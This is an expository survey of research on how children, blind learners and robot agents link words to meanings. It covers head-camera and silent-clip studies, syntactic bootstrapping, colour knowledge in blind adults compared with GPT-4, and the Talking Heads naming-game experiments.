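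After about nine minutes of play, an experimenter put three toys in front of the child, named one, and asked the child to look at it. Yu and Smith tested each name twice and counted it as learned if the child looked at the right toy both times. The children learned 5.5 of the nine names on average, while guessing would have given about one. When a parent said a name that the child went on to learn, the toy filled 6.3% of the child's image on average. For the other names it filled about 4%, no more than when nobody was naming anything.

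Hearing a name more often did not help children learn it. Parents said the learned names 4.5 times each and the others 6.5 times. Yu and Smith suggest that parents may have repeated a name to interest the child in a toy the child didn't care for.

Seeing less can therefore make it easier for a child to understand what a parent is naming. In the mug scene, the box hid something that the teacher went on to talk about. When a toddler holds up a toy, it mostly hides things that the parent is not talking about, and the parent can see the toy and name it. This helps the child find the referent but does not settle what the word means.

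The study was small, and its results are correlations. Interest in a toy may lead a child both to hold it up and to learn its name. Yu and Smith agree that interest matters, but think it may help partly because it gives the child an uncluttered view of the toy. To separate the effects of interest and view, researchers would have to clutter the view of a child who was already interested in a toy.

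Younger infants probably have fewer such views. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that the scenes head cameras record at 8 to 10 months are often cluttered. After the first birthday, some scenes are still cluttered, but there are also long spells in which one object dominates.

A head camera also doesn't record where in the scene the child is looking. *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception* reports that when children between one and three are handling things, 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the image, so the camera is a reasonable guide at those times. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes a study that tracked infants' eyes during toy play. When infants heard a name, they settled on one object instead of looking around at the many in view. A cluttered scene may therefore be less confusing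 to an infant than it looks on the recording, though the infant may settle on the wrong object.

### Guessing with the sound off

Trueswell, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Perceiving referential intent*, used clips of 56 English-speaking families during everyday activities such as meals, baths and housework. In each 40-second clip, a parent said a common noun such as "ball" or "shoe" to a child of about 14 or 18 months. About 15 adults tried to guess each word. The analysis covered 351 clips in which the child did not yet use the word. A child who already knows "ball" may pick up the ball on hearing the word, which would reveal the answer to the viewers.

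Only 18% of the guesses were right. In 202 clips (58%), no more than a tenth of the viewers guessed the word, and in most of these nobody did. In 50 clips (14%), at least half the viewers guessed it. Some clips were misleading, including at least one where all the viewers guessed the same wrong word.

Tamara Medina and her colleagues had found much the same in 2011. At least half the viewers guessed the word in 20 of their 144 clips of nouns, also 14%. Viewers did better in Gillette's original study, where the parents and children were playing with objects, and much better in a 2013 study by Yurovsky, Smith and Yu, who used only moments when a parent named a toy that was present.

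| Study | What the clips showed | Correct guesses for nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Gillette and colleagues | Play with objects | 28% |
| Medina and colleagues | Everyday life at home | 17% |
| Trueswell and colleagues | Everyday life at home, words the child didn't yet use | 18% |
| Yurovsky, Smith and Yu | Play with objects, toy present when named | 58% |

Toy play in a laboratory therefore probably overstates how often children can see what their parents are naming in everyday life. In a fifth of the clips that Trueswell and colleagues analysed, nothing that fitted the word was visible at any point from 20 seconds before the naming to 10 seconds after it.

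Still, a child can be likely to hear a clear naming of a word even when such namings are rare. Suppose each naming has a 14% chance of being clear, independent of the others. A child who hears a word ten times then has a 78% chance of at least one clear naming, and a child who hears it 20 times has a 95% chance. But the child also needs a way to tell the clear namings from the others.

Families differed widely. Viewers correctly guessed 4% of the words in one family and 38% in another. Erica Cartmill and her colleagues, who collected these guesses, found that children from families with clearer namings had larger vocabularies three years later. This clarity was not significantly related to the families' social and economic status. The link with vocabulary suggests that the adults' guesses measure something that helps children learn words, though families with clearer namings may also differ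 in other ways that help.

### The seconds around the word

The clear clips differed in timing, not just in how long the object was in view. Early in the clips, the object was visible about 50% to 60% of the time, whether or not viewers later guessed the word. In the clear ones, it tended to appear just before the parent named it, and a second after the word it was almost always visible. Parents and children also tended to turn their attention to the object in the last three seconds before the word, even when it had been in view nearly all along.

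The parent pointed at the object, held it up or drew attention to it in a similar way in 56% of the clear clips, but in only 10% of the uninformative ones. Once Trueswell and colleagues accounted for where parent and child were attending, knowing about these gestures did not improve their predictions. A gesture seems to help mainly because it is one of several signs of what the parent is attending to.

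To test whether timing mattered, the researchers showed 27 of the clear clips to 94 students and secretly moved some of the beeps. With the beep in the right place, the students guessed about 63% of the words. Moving it by one second made no reliable difference. Moving it two seconds earlier reduced the odds of a correct guess by about 60%, and four seconds earlier reduced them by 80%. Moving it two seconds later had no reliable effect, and four seconds later reduced the odds by two-thirds. Early beeps are probably worse because parent and child usually turn to the object just before the word. When the beep comes early, they seem to turn too late for the word to be about that object.

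Because the clips were otherwise identical, the experiment shows that timing affects how well adults can guess the word. The idea that infants use timing in the same way is only an inference.

### How much pointing gives away

In *Social and discourse contributions to the determination of reference*, Frank, Tenenbaum and Fernald measured how well each cue predicts what a mother is talking about. They analysed about 5,000 utterances from 24 American mothers playing at home with children aged 6 to 20 months. The mothers usually had two toys at a time, such as a dog and a pig.

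Counting which toys were present when a mother said a word was nearly useless for working out which toy the word named. The children heard "pig" almost exactly as often with the toy dog in view as with the toy pig, because the two toys came out together. Yet the people who coded the recordings had little trouble telling which toy the mother meant. They could hear what she said, but the researchers also had the impression that mothers took care to avoid ambiguity.

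The next table shows how often the mother was talking about the toy that each cue picked out, and what share of all her references each cue identified.

| Cue | Correct when present | Share of references identified |
|---|---|---|
| Mother points at a toy | 78% | 10% |
| Mother looks at it | 55% | 36% |
| Mother holds it | 42% | 49% |
| Child looks at it | 49% | 62% |
| Child holds it | 43% | 41% |
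| Mother has just been talking about it | 53% | 52% |

Pointing is by far the most reliable cue, but it is rare, and it still indicated the wrong toy about one time in five. Mothers of children aged about 6 and 12 months pointed most when starting to talk about a toy, so a child who notices a point would benefit from assuming that the next few sentences are about the same toy. With the 18-month-olds, mothers seemed to point to parts of a toy, which makes pointing more informative if the child understands this and more misleading otherwise.

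The child's own gaze identified more references than any other cue. This supports Yurovsky's point that children would often be right to assume that a new word names whatever they are looking at, though they would be wrong about half the time. The figures for gaze are less certain than the others, because two people coding the same videos often disagreed about where mother or child was looking.

Frank and colleagues then trained a simple statistical program to combine cues from the mother's behaviour, the child's behaviour and what the mother had just been talking about. It identified the right object in 61.5% of the utterances that referred to one. Any two of these sources worked as well as all three, because they overlap. When mother and child are both looking at the dog, for example, the child's gaze adds little to the mother's.

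### How often speech matches what the child sees

These studies looked at common nouns or toy play, but infants hear many other kinds of talk. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 325 hours of speech from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings. The recordings came from the English-speaking families of 19 children aged 5 to 36 months. Because this was too much speech to check by hand, the researchers used CLIP, a vision-language model, which is a neural network trained to relate images and text. They used it to score how well each utterance matched the images recorded while someone was saying it, and kept the best score.

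Only 12.6% of the utterances closely matched something in the child's view. The share was closer to 8% in some families and 16% in others. Many of the poorly matched utterances were about absent things, such as the cows the child would see in Ohio, or came from adults talking to each other.

Tan and colleagues also had people choose which of four images went with an utterance, or which of four utterances went with an image. People did better on pairs that CLIP had scored highly. Near the threshold for a close match, they got about half right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. So the scores are informative but crude. CLIP gave a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" paired with a kitchen scene where no fork was visible. It also gave high scores when a parent was reading aloud and the same words were visible on the page, which would not help an infant who can't read.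 It gave low scores to some pairs that people could match.

The similarity between the 12.6% and the 14% of clear clips in the guessing studies is probably a coincidence. The guessing studies included only nouns that parents said to their children. Tan and colleagues included all kinds of utterances, and an utterance can match the scene without making clear which object a particular word names.

### One guess or a running tally

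Researchers disagree about how children learn from such material. Chen Yu and Linda Smith, among others, hold that learners gradually accumulate statistics about many possible pairings of words and objects. In their 2007 and 2008 experiments, adults and infants heard several words and saw several objects at once, with no sign of which word went with which object. The right pairs recurred from trial to trial, and both groups learned them. John Trueswell, Lila Gleitman and their colleagues think that learners usually make a single guess at a word's meaning, then keep or replace it when they hear the word again.

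Suppose a child hears "dax" on Monday with a mug, a saucer and a teapot in view, and guesses that it means saucer. On Tuesday, the child hears it again with only the mug and a newspaper in view. A child who kept track of which objects were in view will choose the mug, because it was there both times, but a child who remembers only the guess "saucer" has to guess again and will choose the mug half the time.

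Medina and her colleagues showed adults a series of clips for the same word. When all the clips were unclear, the adults did no better after several than after one. They improved only when the series included a clear clip. They were also as confident about correct guesses from unclear clips as about those from clear clips, although the unclear clips should have brought more alternatives to mind. This suggests that they were judging one guess at a time instead of comparing many.

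The experiment with the moved beeps suggests how learners might recognise a clear naming. Viewers were more confident about their correct guesses than about their wrong ones, even though they weren't told which were correct. When the beep came one second early, they were less confident even when they guessed correctly. Trueswell and colleagues propose that learners notice when the timing is wrong for the meaning they have in mind, and so disregard most namings and learn mainly from a few good ones.

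The low success rate on individual clips doesn't by itself count against the tally. As with Tilles and Fontanari's counting learner, the right meaning only has to come up more often than any single wrong one, and 18% could be enough if the wrong guesses are scattered. They do seem to be scattered within clips, where 15 viewers gave between seven and eight different words on average. Medina's result is stronger evidence against the tally, because it suggests that adults don't benefit from seeing a series of unclear clips.

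However, that result may depend on the camera angle. Yurovsky, Smith and Yu ran a similar test with ambiguous clips from two angles. Viewers improved over a series of clips when they saw the scene through the child's camera, but not when they saw it from the side of the room. They guessed equally well from both angles when they saw a single clip, so the child's view seems to help mainly when people can combine several namings. All the clips showed toy play with the named toy present, so they don't establish that a tally would work on a typical day at home.

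What counts as learning a word also matters. In *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* (Schoener, Johnson and Suanda, 2025), 60 adults saw nine pages from children's picture books for each of eight invented words. The researchers had removed the text, which contained a noun such as "apple", and had checked that few people could guess the noun from any one page. The adults then saw two new pages, chose the one more likely to go with the invented word, and guessed which English noun the invented word stood for. In a second experiment, another 60 adults did the same with pages from which nobody had guessed the noun.

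The adults gave the exact noun 56% of the time in the first experiment and 29% in the second. When they got the noun wrong, they still chose the right page 66% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also beat chance on words whose noun they never guessed, so they had evidently learned something about those words. For example, someone who has seen several kitchens and orchards labelled "blicket" has a good chance of picking another kitchen without knowing that the word means "apple".

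Either theory can explain this. A learner who holds the single guess "fruit" will often choose the page with apples, and so will a learner who has kept a loose record of everything on the earlier pages. Schoener and colleagues therefore suggest treating which namings help as a separate question from what learners store. Their experiment supports the view that unclear namings can help, at least in picture books, where a page may offer more clues to a word's meaning than a typical moment at home.

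There are also options besides these two theories. Blythe and colleagues simulated a learner that held one guess but kept a tally to choose the next one. Yu and Smith tracked the eyes of 15-month-olds in a statistical learning task and report that the infants who succeeded seemed to have singled out the right object on some early trials. This would be expected if even a learner that keeps a tally mostly counts the objects it looks at. The evidence for a single guess seems somewhat stronger for adults watching scenes of everyday life, but the question is still open for infants.

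### What the recordings leave out

Like the viewers in Caplan and colleagues' experiment, the adults who watch these clips already know the language. Trueswell and colleagues reply that anyone who hears an unknown language has to connect its words with the world, however sophisticated they are otherwise. This is a good reply about finding the referent, but it doesn't show that an infant would consider the same meanings as an adult.

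Testing the children also doesn't show what they took a name to mean, for the same reason as in the experiments with buckets and barriers. Each toy in Yu and Smith's study had a simple shape and a single colour, and the test used the same toys, so a child who took a name to mean a shape, a colour or just that one toy could have passed.

All the recordings described here are of English-speaking families, and many show parents who had agreed to sit down and play. Frank and colleagues analysed only the American recordings from an earlier study of American and Japanese mothers. They note that cultures vary considerably in how much adults adapt their naming to children, and cite Elinor Ochs's 1988 study of language learning in a Samoan village. The figures for pointing and gaze may therefore be quite different elsewhere.

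Children also learn to talk in communities where adults rarely name things for infants, so frequent naming games can't be essential. Nameera Akhtar and Morton Ann Gernsbacher concluded in a 2007 review that children can learn words without joint attention too, though Trueswell and colleagues think it helps a great deal early on. Communities where adults rarely name things could provide a useful test of the two theories. If children learn mainly from clear namings, those who hear very few should either learn their first words later or find moments in other people's conversations when a word's meaning is clear. Recordings from the child's point of view could show how often such moments occur, but the studies described here did not include these communities.

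## Learners who cannot see, and words for things nobody can see

Blindness from birth is the clearest natural case of lasting partial perception. Most of the cues in the recordings of family life, such as gaze and pointing, depend on sight. If someone names an object out of reach and points at it, a blind child hears the word but can't tell from the pointing what it refers to, and may not even know that anyone has pointed.

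Bedny and Saxe (2012), in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, point out that blind infants also have no access to gaze or facial expressions, and little way of knowing that two people nearby are hugging. Parents, in turn, can't tell from a blind child's eyes what interests the child. Reaching can show interest instead, but it starts later in blind infants. According to Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, sighted infants reach for things they see within their first six weeks, while blind infants start to reach for things they hear at about 8 to 12 months.

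### First words without sight

Campbell and colleagues compared 40 blind children aged 7 to 57 months with 6,574 sighted children, using a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. On average, a blind child said as many words as a typical sighted child about seven months younger. Sight evidently helps with early words, but the blind children varied widely, and about a fifth were ahead of the typical sighted child their age.

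The researchers then paired each blind child with a sighted child who said the same number of words. The two groups used a similar mix of nouns, verbs and topics. Blind children said about as many words that sighted adults rate as mainly visual as sighted children did. One such word was "playground", though a child can also hear and touch a playground. Blind children were less likely to say words for things people experience only by sight. The checklist records which words a child says but can't show what the child means by them.

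### Looking with the hands

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years. Blind children start saying "look" and "see" at about 30 months, as early as sighted children. To find out what these words meant to the children, the researchers gave instructions to a blind three-year-old girl and four blindfolded sighted three-year-olds.

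A sighted child of this age tilts their head back when told to "look up", even when blindfolded, but the blind child raised her hands. All the children tapped or banged a table when told to touch it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over the surface. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she only banged it, and she explored it once she was told that she could look.

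Landau and Gleitman conclude that all five children took "look" to mean exploring something with the sense one mainly uses to identify objects. For the blind girl that sense was touch. But when told to look with their hands, the sighted children still turned their eyes to the table and moved their hands pointlessly, for example by putting their palms together. This fits the conclusion less well, since for them "look" may have meant only using the eyes.

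The girl also understood that other people looked at things differently from her. If someone said "Let Mommy touch", she put the object in her mother's hand, but for "Let Mommy see" she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers. When told to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put her body in the way. So by the age of three she knew that sight works at a distance and along a line, and that a barrier blocks it. The learner behind the cereal box went wrong by overlooking this kind of difference in view.

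All these findings come from one blind child, but Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the test of "look" with a totally blind three-year-old boy, who also used his hands.

Colour words are a harder case, since nobody can feel a colour. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but think "yellow" meant their texture. Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Landau and Gleitman describe in a 1985 book, did not make this mistake. She knew that colours belong to physical things and that people perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

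### What blind adults know about appearance

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, had 25 adults who were blind from birth and 22 sighted adults each rate about 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning. For verbs of seeing and of giving off light, the two groups' ratings were indistinguishable. Both groups separated a brief peek from a long stare, and a steady glow from a flash.

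Blind and sighted people agree less fully about colours. In earlier studies, both groups on average arranged colours in a circle, with red next to orange, orange next to yellow, and so on round to violet and back to red. Some blind people reproduced this circle, but others arranged the colours very differently.

Blind and sighted people differ more in their knowledge of particular facts about appearance. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The middle column of the table shows the correlation between the two groups' piles, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how easily sighted people put each feature into words, and is higher when they use few words and agree on them.

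| Feature | Match between blind and sighted | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour. They should have done best on it if they learned mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, because colour takes only a word or two to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, and their errors support this. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference fails for colour, because animals as different as swans, sheep and polar bears are all white.

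Another possible explanation for the result on colour is that people seldom mention an animal's colour, though it is easy to describe, because everyone they talk to can see it. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about colour less than shape. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that what sighted people say doesn't help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people had few descriptions to memorise, and their poor results on colour don't show that they prefer to infer. The furry hippos and the odd giraffe are still good evidence for inference, because nobody would have described the animals to them that way.

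### Why two stop signs match

Someone can be wrong about an object's colour and still understand how colour works. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked people what colours objects were, why they had those colours, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. All the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only about half the blind participants did. Both groups thought that two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that a blind participant who thought polar bears were black reasoned sensibly that black would absorb heat and keep them warm. The groups also agreed about imaginary objects from a remote island, which they could not have learned about beforehand.

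Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) later asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and in each pair having many colours helps only one object serve its purpose. Both groups said that objects like the fairy tale book would have more colours, by about the same margin. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted participant referred to the fairy tale books at home.

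The researchers put the same questions to a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, that was trained only on text. The next table shows the correlations. The first column of figures averages the results for individual people and the second uses group averages, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
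| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Text evidently contains a lot of information about how colourful things are, but it is less clear how GPT-4 uses it. Hauptman and colleagues think the model may rely on its enormous memory instead of reasoning, as people do, about what a maker intended. Its explanations don't settle this, since it justified its answer about instruction manuals by referring to the ones it had seen. Specific colours are easier for such a model than for blind people. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, facts that few people would hear often enough to remember. But some smaller models give green for bananas, because writers are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual.

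### Words that nobody can show

A parent can show a mug to a sighted child or put it in a blind child's hands, but can't do either with a thought. *Hard Words* (Gleitman and colleagues, 2005) divides words by how children can learn them. Easy words are mostly nouns for familiar, concrete things, and a beginner can learn them by matching words to the surroundings. Matching isn't enough for hard words such as "think". Children use the easy words to work out how sentences are built, then use sentence structure to learn the hard words, a process called syntactic bootstrapping.

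Landau and Gleitman had arrived at the idea by asking how a blind child could have learned "look". They studied 15 hours of video of the girl and her mother, recorded before the girl used the word freely. As they first expected, her mother said "look" and "see" when something was within the girl's reach, but she also used nearly every other common verb at such moments, including "play" and "put".

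The sentences were more informative. Among the common verbs, only "look" and "see" came with a whole clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home". "Give" and "put" appeared with both a thing and a destination, as in "She gave the book to Mary", but "see" never did. Together, the sentence patterns and the nearness of objects were enough to distinguish every common verb from the others. The analysis shows that the child had this information, but it doesn't show whether she used it.

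The same method works for "think". Suppose a child knows the nouns "Granny", "mug" and "cupboard" and hears "Granny norps that the mug is in the cupboard". Granny is walking to the cupboard, but the mug is on the windowsill, where the child left it.

Suppose a learner hears "Granny norps that the mug is in the cupboard." From the scene alone, "norp" might mean walk, reach or want. The word order shows that norping is something Granny does. "Norps" is followed by a claim that could be true or false, and "walk" and "reach" can't be followed by a claim like that. So "norp" probably relates a person to a claim, as "see", "say", "know", "hope" and "think" do. Other sentences containing "norp" narrow down its meaning further.

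| Sentence pattern | bring | see | say | think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granny ___s the mug to Mary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Granny ___s the mug | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Granny ___s that the mug is here | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Granny ___s to Mary that the mug is here | No | No | Yes | No |

If the child hears "norp" many times, but only in the third pattern, it is unlikely to mean "see" or "say". "Know" and "hope" can both appear in that pattern, so the child needs the scene again to judge whether either fits. Granny can't know that the mug is in the cupboard, because it isn't there. If she also norps that it will rain on the day of her picnic, she is probably not hoping. That leaves "think" and words with similar meanings, such as "believe". None of these steps requires anyone to observe a thought, and a blind child could follow them all as long as she knew where the mug was.

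Several experiments show that children use grammar in this way. Roger Brown found in 1957 that preschool children interpreted a nonsense word differently depending on its part of speech. White and Lidz cite evidence that even 12-month-olds take a new noun to name a kind of object. In the mug scene, "the other dax" uses "dax" as a noun, which would have given the learner a reason to think it meant "mug" rather than "blue". Letitia Naigles tested verbs by showing two-year-olds a duck pushing a rabbit into a squat while both animals waved their arms. Children who had heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" later looked more at the pushing, and those who had heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping" looked more at the waving.

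Gleitman and Trueswell (2018), in *Easy Words*, describe learning from scenes as slow and error-prone, and learning from sentence structure as fast and nearly error-free. Learning from sentence structure requires learners to remember the sentences in which they heard a word, yet adults in the studies with silent clips seemed to forget the earlier scenes. Lidz (2019), in *Learning, Memory, and Syntactic Bootstrapping*, argues that we should expect learners to remember sentences better than scenes, because they assume that words with similar meanings occur in similar sentences, which gives them a reason to remember the sentences.

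Campbell and colleagues suggest that blind children may struggle with their first words and then make better use of sentence structure. This would explain how a slow start leads to normal adult language. But in their sample the delay was larger in older children, so if blind children catch up, they do so after the ages studied.

Grammar sorts words into groups better than it separates the words within a group. "Red" and "green" fit all the same sentences, as do "peek" and "glance". Syntactic bootstrapping can therefore explain how a blind child learns that "look" concerns perception, but the child needs to hear facts such as "grass is green" to learn which colour is which.

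### The same meaning or the same use

On one reading of this evidence, blind and sighted people mean the same by "look" and "red" and differ only in how they check whether the words apply. On another, they have coordinated their use of the words but mean partly different things by them, just as artificial agents can coordinate on words without sharing concepts.

The ratings of verbs such as "peek" and "sparkle" suggest that blind and sighted people share their meanings. Brain scans also support this. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025) found no especially large differences between blind and sighted people hearing words for animals and for kinds of light. Colour words may be an exception. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a study in which people judged the similarity of colour words.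 Activity in the visual cortex reflected these similarities in sighted people, but in blind people activity in areas associated with language did. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in another study could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them.

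These findings show that colour has a different place in blind people's thinking, but not that "red" has a different meaning for them, if a meaning is the rule that determines what a word applies to. Someone who can't tell gold from brass still means gold by "gold" if they would accept a jeweller's test. Likewise, a blind person who accepts a sighted friend's answer about whether a mug is blue still means blue by "blue".

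The friend may not have to answer often. Suppose a blind woman knows that red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet form a circle in that order. She has one tile of each colour and a device that measures how similar any two tiles are. If the colours are evenly spaced, there are 12 ways to name the tiles that fit the measurements, because she can begin the circle at any tile and go round in either direction. Once the friend names one tile, only two ways are left, and naming a neighbouring tile leaves just one. She could then use the device to name the colours of new things without knowing what red looks like.

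Researchers could test whether blind and sighted people disagree about the animals or about what colour words mean by first giving both groups the same facts. Someone who says that polar bears are black may only be misinformed. If blind people learned the usual colours of 30 animals and then sorted them as sighted people do, the earlier disagreement was about the animals. If they still sorted them differently, and by more than sighted people differ among themselves, that would be some evidence that they mean something different by the words, provided they remembered the facts and understood the task in the same way.

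A better test for "look" would be a case where the possible rules give different answers, such as a bat that finds a moth by sound. The bat is looking at the moth if "look" means exploring with one's main sense, but not if it means using the eyes. Blind and sighted children who answered differently would have different rules, even if they understood each other well at home.

The twelfth-century philosopher Ibn Tufayl imagined a blind man who regained his sight, walked through his city and found that the colours matched what others had told him. One could test real people by restoring their sight and asking them to pick out something red, but failing would not necessarily show that they had misunderstood the word. Bedny and Saxe report that people who regain sight as adults continue to have serious visual problems, so a failure could be due to their vision. Even with perfect vision, they might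 have to learn to recognise red, just as someone who has always known what an oboe is may not recognise its sound the first time.

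## Robots and simulated agents that agree on words

A robot's designers can print out the rule it has attached to a word and compare it with the one its partner uses, whereas nobody can directly see the rule a child has attached to "dax". Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, describes a public experiment from 1999 in which robots made up words and used them with one another. The robots often communicated successfully while meaning different things by the same word.

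### The guessing game

Two cameras stood about a metre apart in front of a whiteboard with geometric shapes on it. Each camera served as the body of a software agent. The agents began with no words or concepts, and travelled over the internet between sites in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris.

For each game, the system randomly picks one agent as the speaker and another as the hearer. The speaker moves its camera until it finds a spot with at least two shapes, and the hearer turns its camera to the same spot. Suppose they find a triangle and a rectangle in the same shade of grey. Each agent measures features of the shapes on scales from 0 to 1. The triangle gets 0.35 for horizontal position and 0.40 for vertical position, and the rectangle gets 0.70 and 0.85.

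The speaker chooses the triangle and looks for a category that fits it and nothing else in view. Agents form categories by cutting a scale in half, and they cut the halves again if they need finer categories. Shade doesn't single out the triangle here, but "vertical position below 0.5" (roughly "low") does. The speaker then says the word that has worked best for this category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, for example "lu".

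The hearer looks up "lu" in its own vocabulary, applies the meaning it finds to its own image, and points by turning its camera to the shape that fits. The game succeeds if that shape is the triangle. If the hearer chooses the wrong shape or doesn't know the word, the speaker points at the triangle. The hearer then looks for a category that would have picked out the triangle and stores it as a possible meaning of "lu".

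Both agents keep a score for every link between a word and a meaning. After a success, they raise the score of the link they used and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. A word with a slightly higher score therefore gets used more, succeeds more often and gains an even higher score. Members of the public could teach the agents words online. Some tried "gauche" and "links", the French and German for "left", but the agents came to favour "wogglesplat" over both.

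Lewis's signalling game is simpler than the Talking Heads experiment because the sender and receiver already know the possible states. The agents in the experiment build their own categories, but they all take the same kinds of measurement and divide the scales in the same way. Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that methods which gave agents less similar categories made it harder for them to agree on words.

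The 1999 experiment ran for four months and 400,000 games, and the population grew to almost 2,000 agents. Over roughly the first 200,000 games, the success rate was generally between 70% and 80%. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but they came to rely on about 100 words. Eight words made up about 80% of use. Four of these were for positions (top, bottom, left and right), and the others were for red, green, blue and light.

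Pointing mattered most at the start. In the first days of the experiment, a programming error kept hearers from identifying the shape the speaker was pointing at, which is probably why the vocabulary collapsed. Agents in Paris quickly built up a new one after Steels and a colleague fixed this and some smaller errors. In a simulation with 20 agents and ten meanings, no shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable. One formed once pointing became accurate, and it survived when the researchers made pointing unreliable again, since by then the agents could rely on the words themselves.

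### What "lu" means to each of them

In the example, the triangle is both low and on the left, so a hearer who sees the speaker point at it may conclude that "lu" means "left". The next time this scene comes up, the speaker says "lu" to mean "low", the hearer looks for something on the left, and the game succeeds. If everything low on the board were also on the left, and vice versa, the agents would never find out that they disagreed.

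A different scene can expose the disagreement. If there are several shapes on the left but only one low down, the hearer can't tell which one is "lu". The speaker points, and the hearer stores "low" as a second meaning, which competes with the first. Something similar happened with the word "bozopite", which could mean either "large in area" or "wide". The two meanings coexisted for a long time because large shapes are usually wide. "Large in area" eventually became dominant after enough scenes where the two meanings applied to different shapes, such as those with tall, narrow shapes.

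Spranger and Beuls (2016), in *Referential Uncertainty and Word Learning in High-dimensional, Continuous Meaning Spaces*, distinguish models of word learning by where the learner's uncertainty comes from. If words stand for whole objects, the learner only has to work out which object the speaker means, so there is no uncertainty when only one is present. If words can stand for features, a learner looking at a single object still doesn't know which of its features the word names. Caplan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between referential and semantic ambiguity. Pointing in the guessing game removes the uncertainty about the object but not about the feature.

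### Left for one, right for the other

Agents can also attach the same meaning to a word and still pick out different objects. Suppose "wogglesplat" means "in the left half of my view" to both agents, and the hearer's view is shifted to the right by a fifth of its width. A shape just right of the middle of the speaker's view is then left of the middle of the hearer's. If the shapes are spread evenly over the area that both can see, the agents will disagree about a quarter of them. If the agents stood on opposite sides of a table, they would disagree about nearly all the shapes.

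The word then succeeds in some games and fails in others for no reason that either agent can detect, so its score goes up and down. "Left" may stop applying when the viewpoint changes, but a red square is red from both positions, so words for broad colour categories, such as "red", don't have this problem. Colours can still look slightly different from each position because light falls differently at different angles, and Steels and colleagues found that words for very fine differences in light hardly spread.

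Even so, half of the eight most common words described positions, probably because the cameras stood side by side and faced a flat board. A sideways shift in view doesn't affect "top" and "bottom", and it affects "left" and "right" only near the middle.

In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) made the problem harder by using robot dogs that walked around a room. When two of them could see each other and an orange ball, an experimenter pushed the ball with a stick. One robot then described the movement to the other in words that had to distinguish it from earlier movements. The hearer knew which event the speaker meant and only had to work out which feature the speaker was describing. A game succeeded if the hearer knew all the words and the description was true and distinctive of what the hearer had seen.

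| What the robots saw and computed | Games that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Both used the same camera | 90% |
| Each used its own camera and ignored the other's viewpoint | Under 10% |
| Each used its own camera and computed the other's viewpoint | 90% |
| The same, with the chosen viewpoint expressed in words | Somewhat lower at first, similar after more games |

With a shared camera, the robots quickly settled on about ten words. With separate cameras, the same program almost always failed, because a ball that rolled to the right for one robot might roll to the left for the other. To compute the other's viewpoint, a robot had to see where its partner stood and work out geometrically how the scene looked from there. The hearer then tried each description from both viewpoints. When the robots also had to say whose viewpoint they were using, they invented words for "from my side" and "from your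 side", and the hearer had to do far less of this computing.

*The impact of adding perspective-taking to spatial referencing during human–robot interaction* reports a user study in which participants found objects faster when a robot described the location from the participants' viewpoint.

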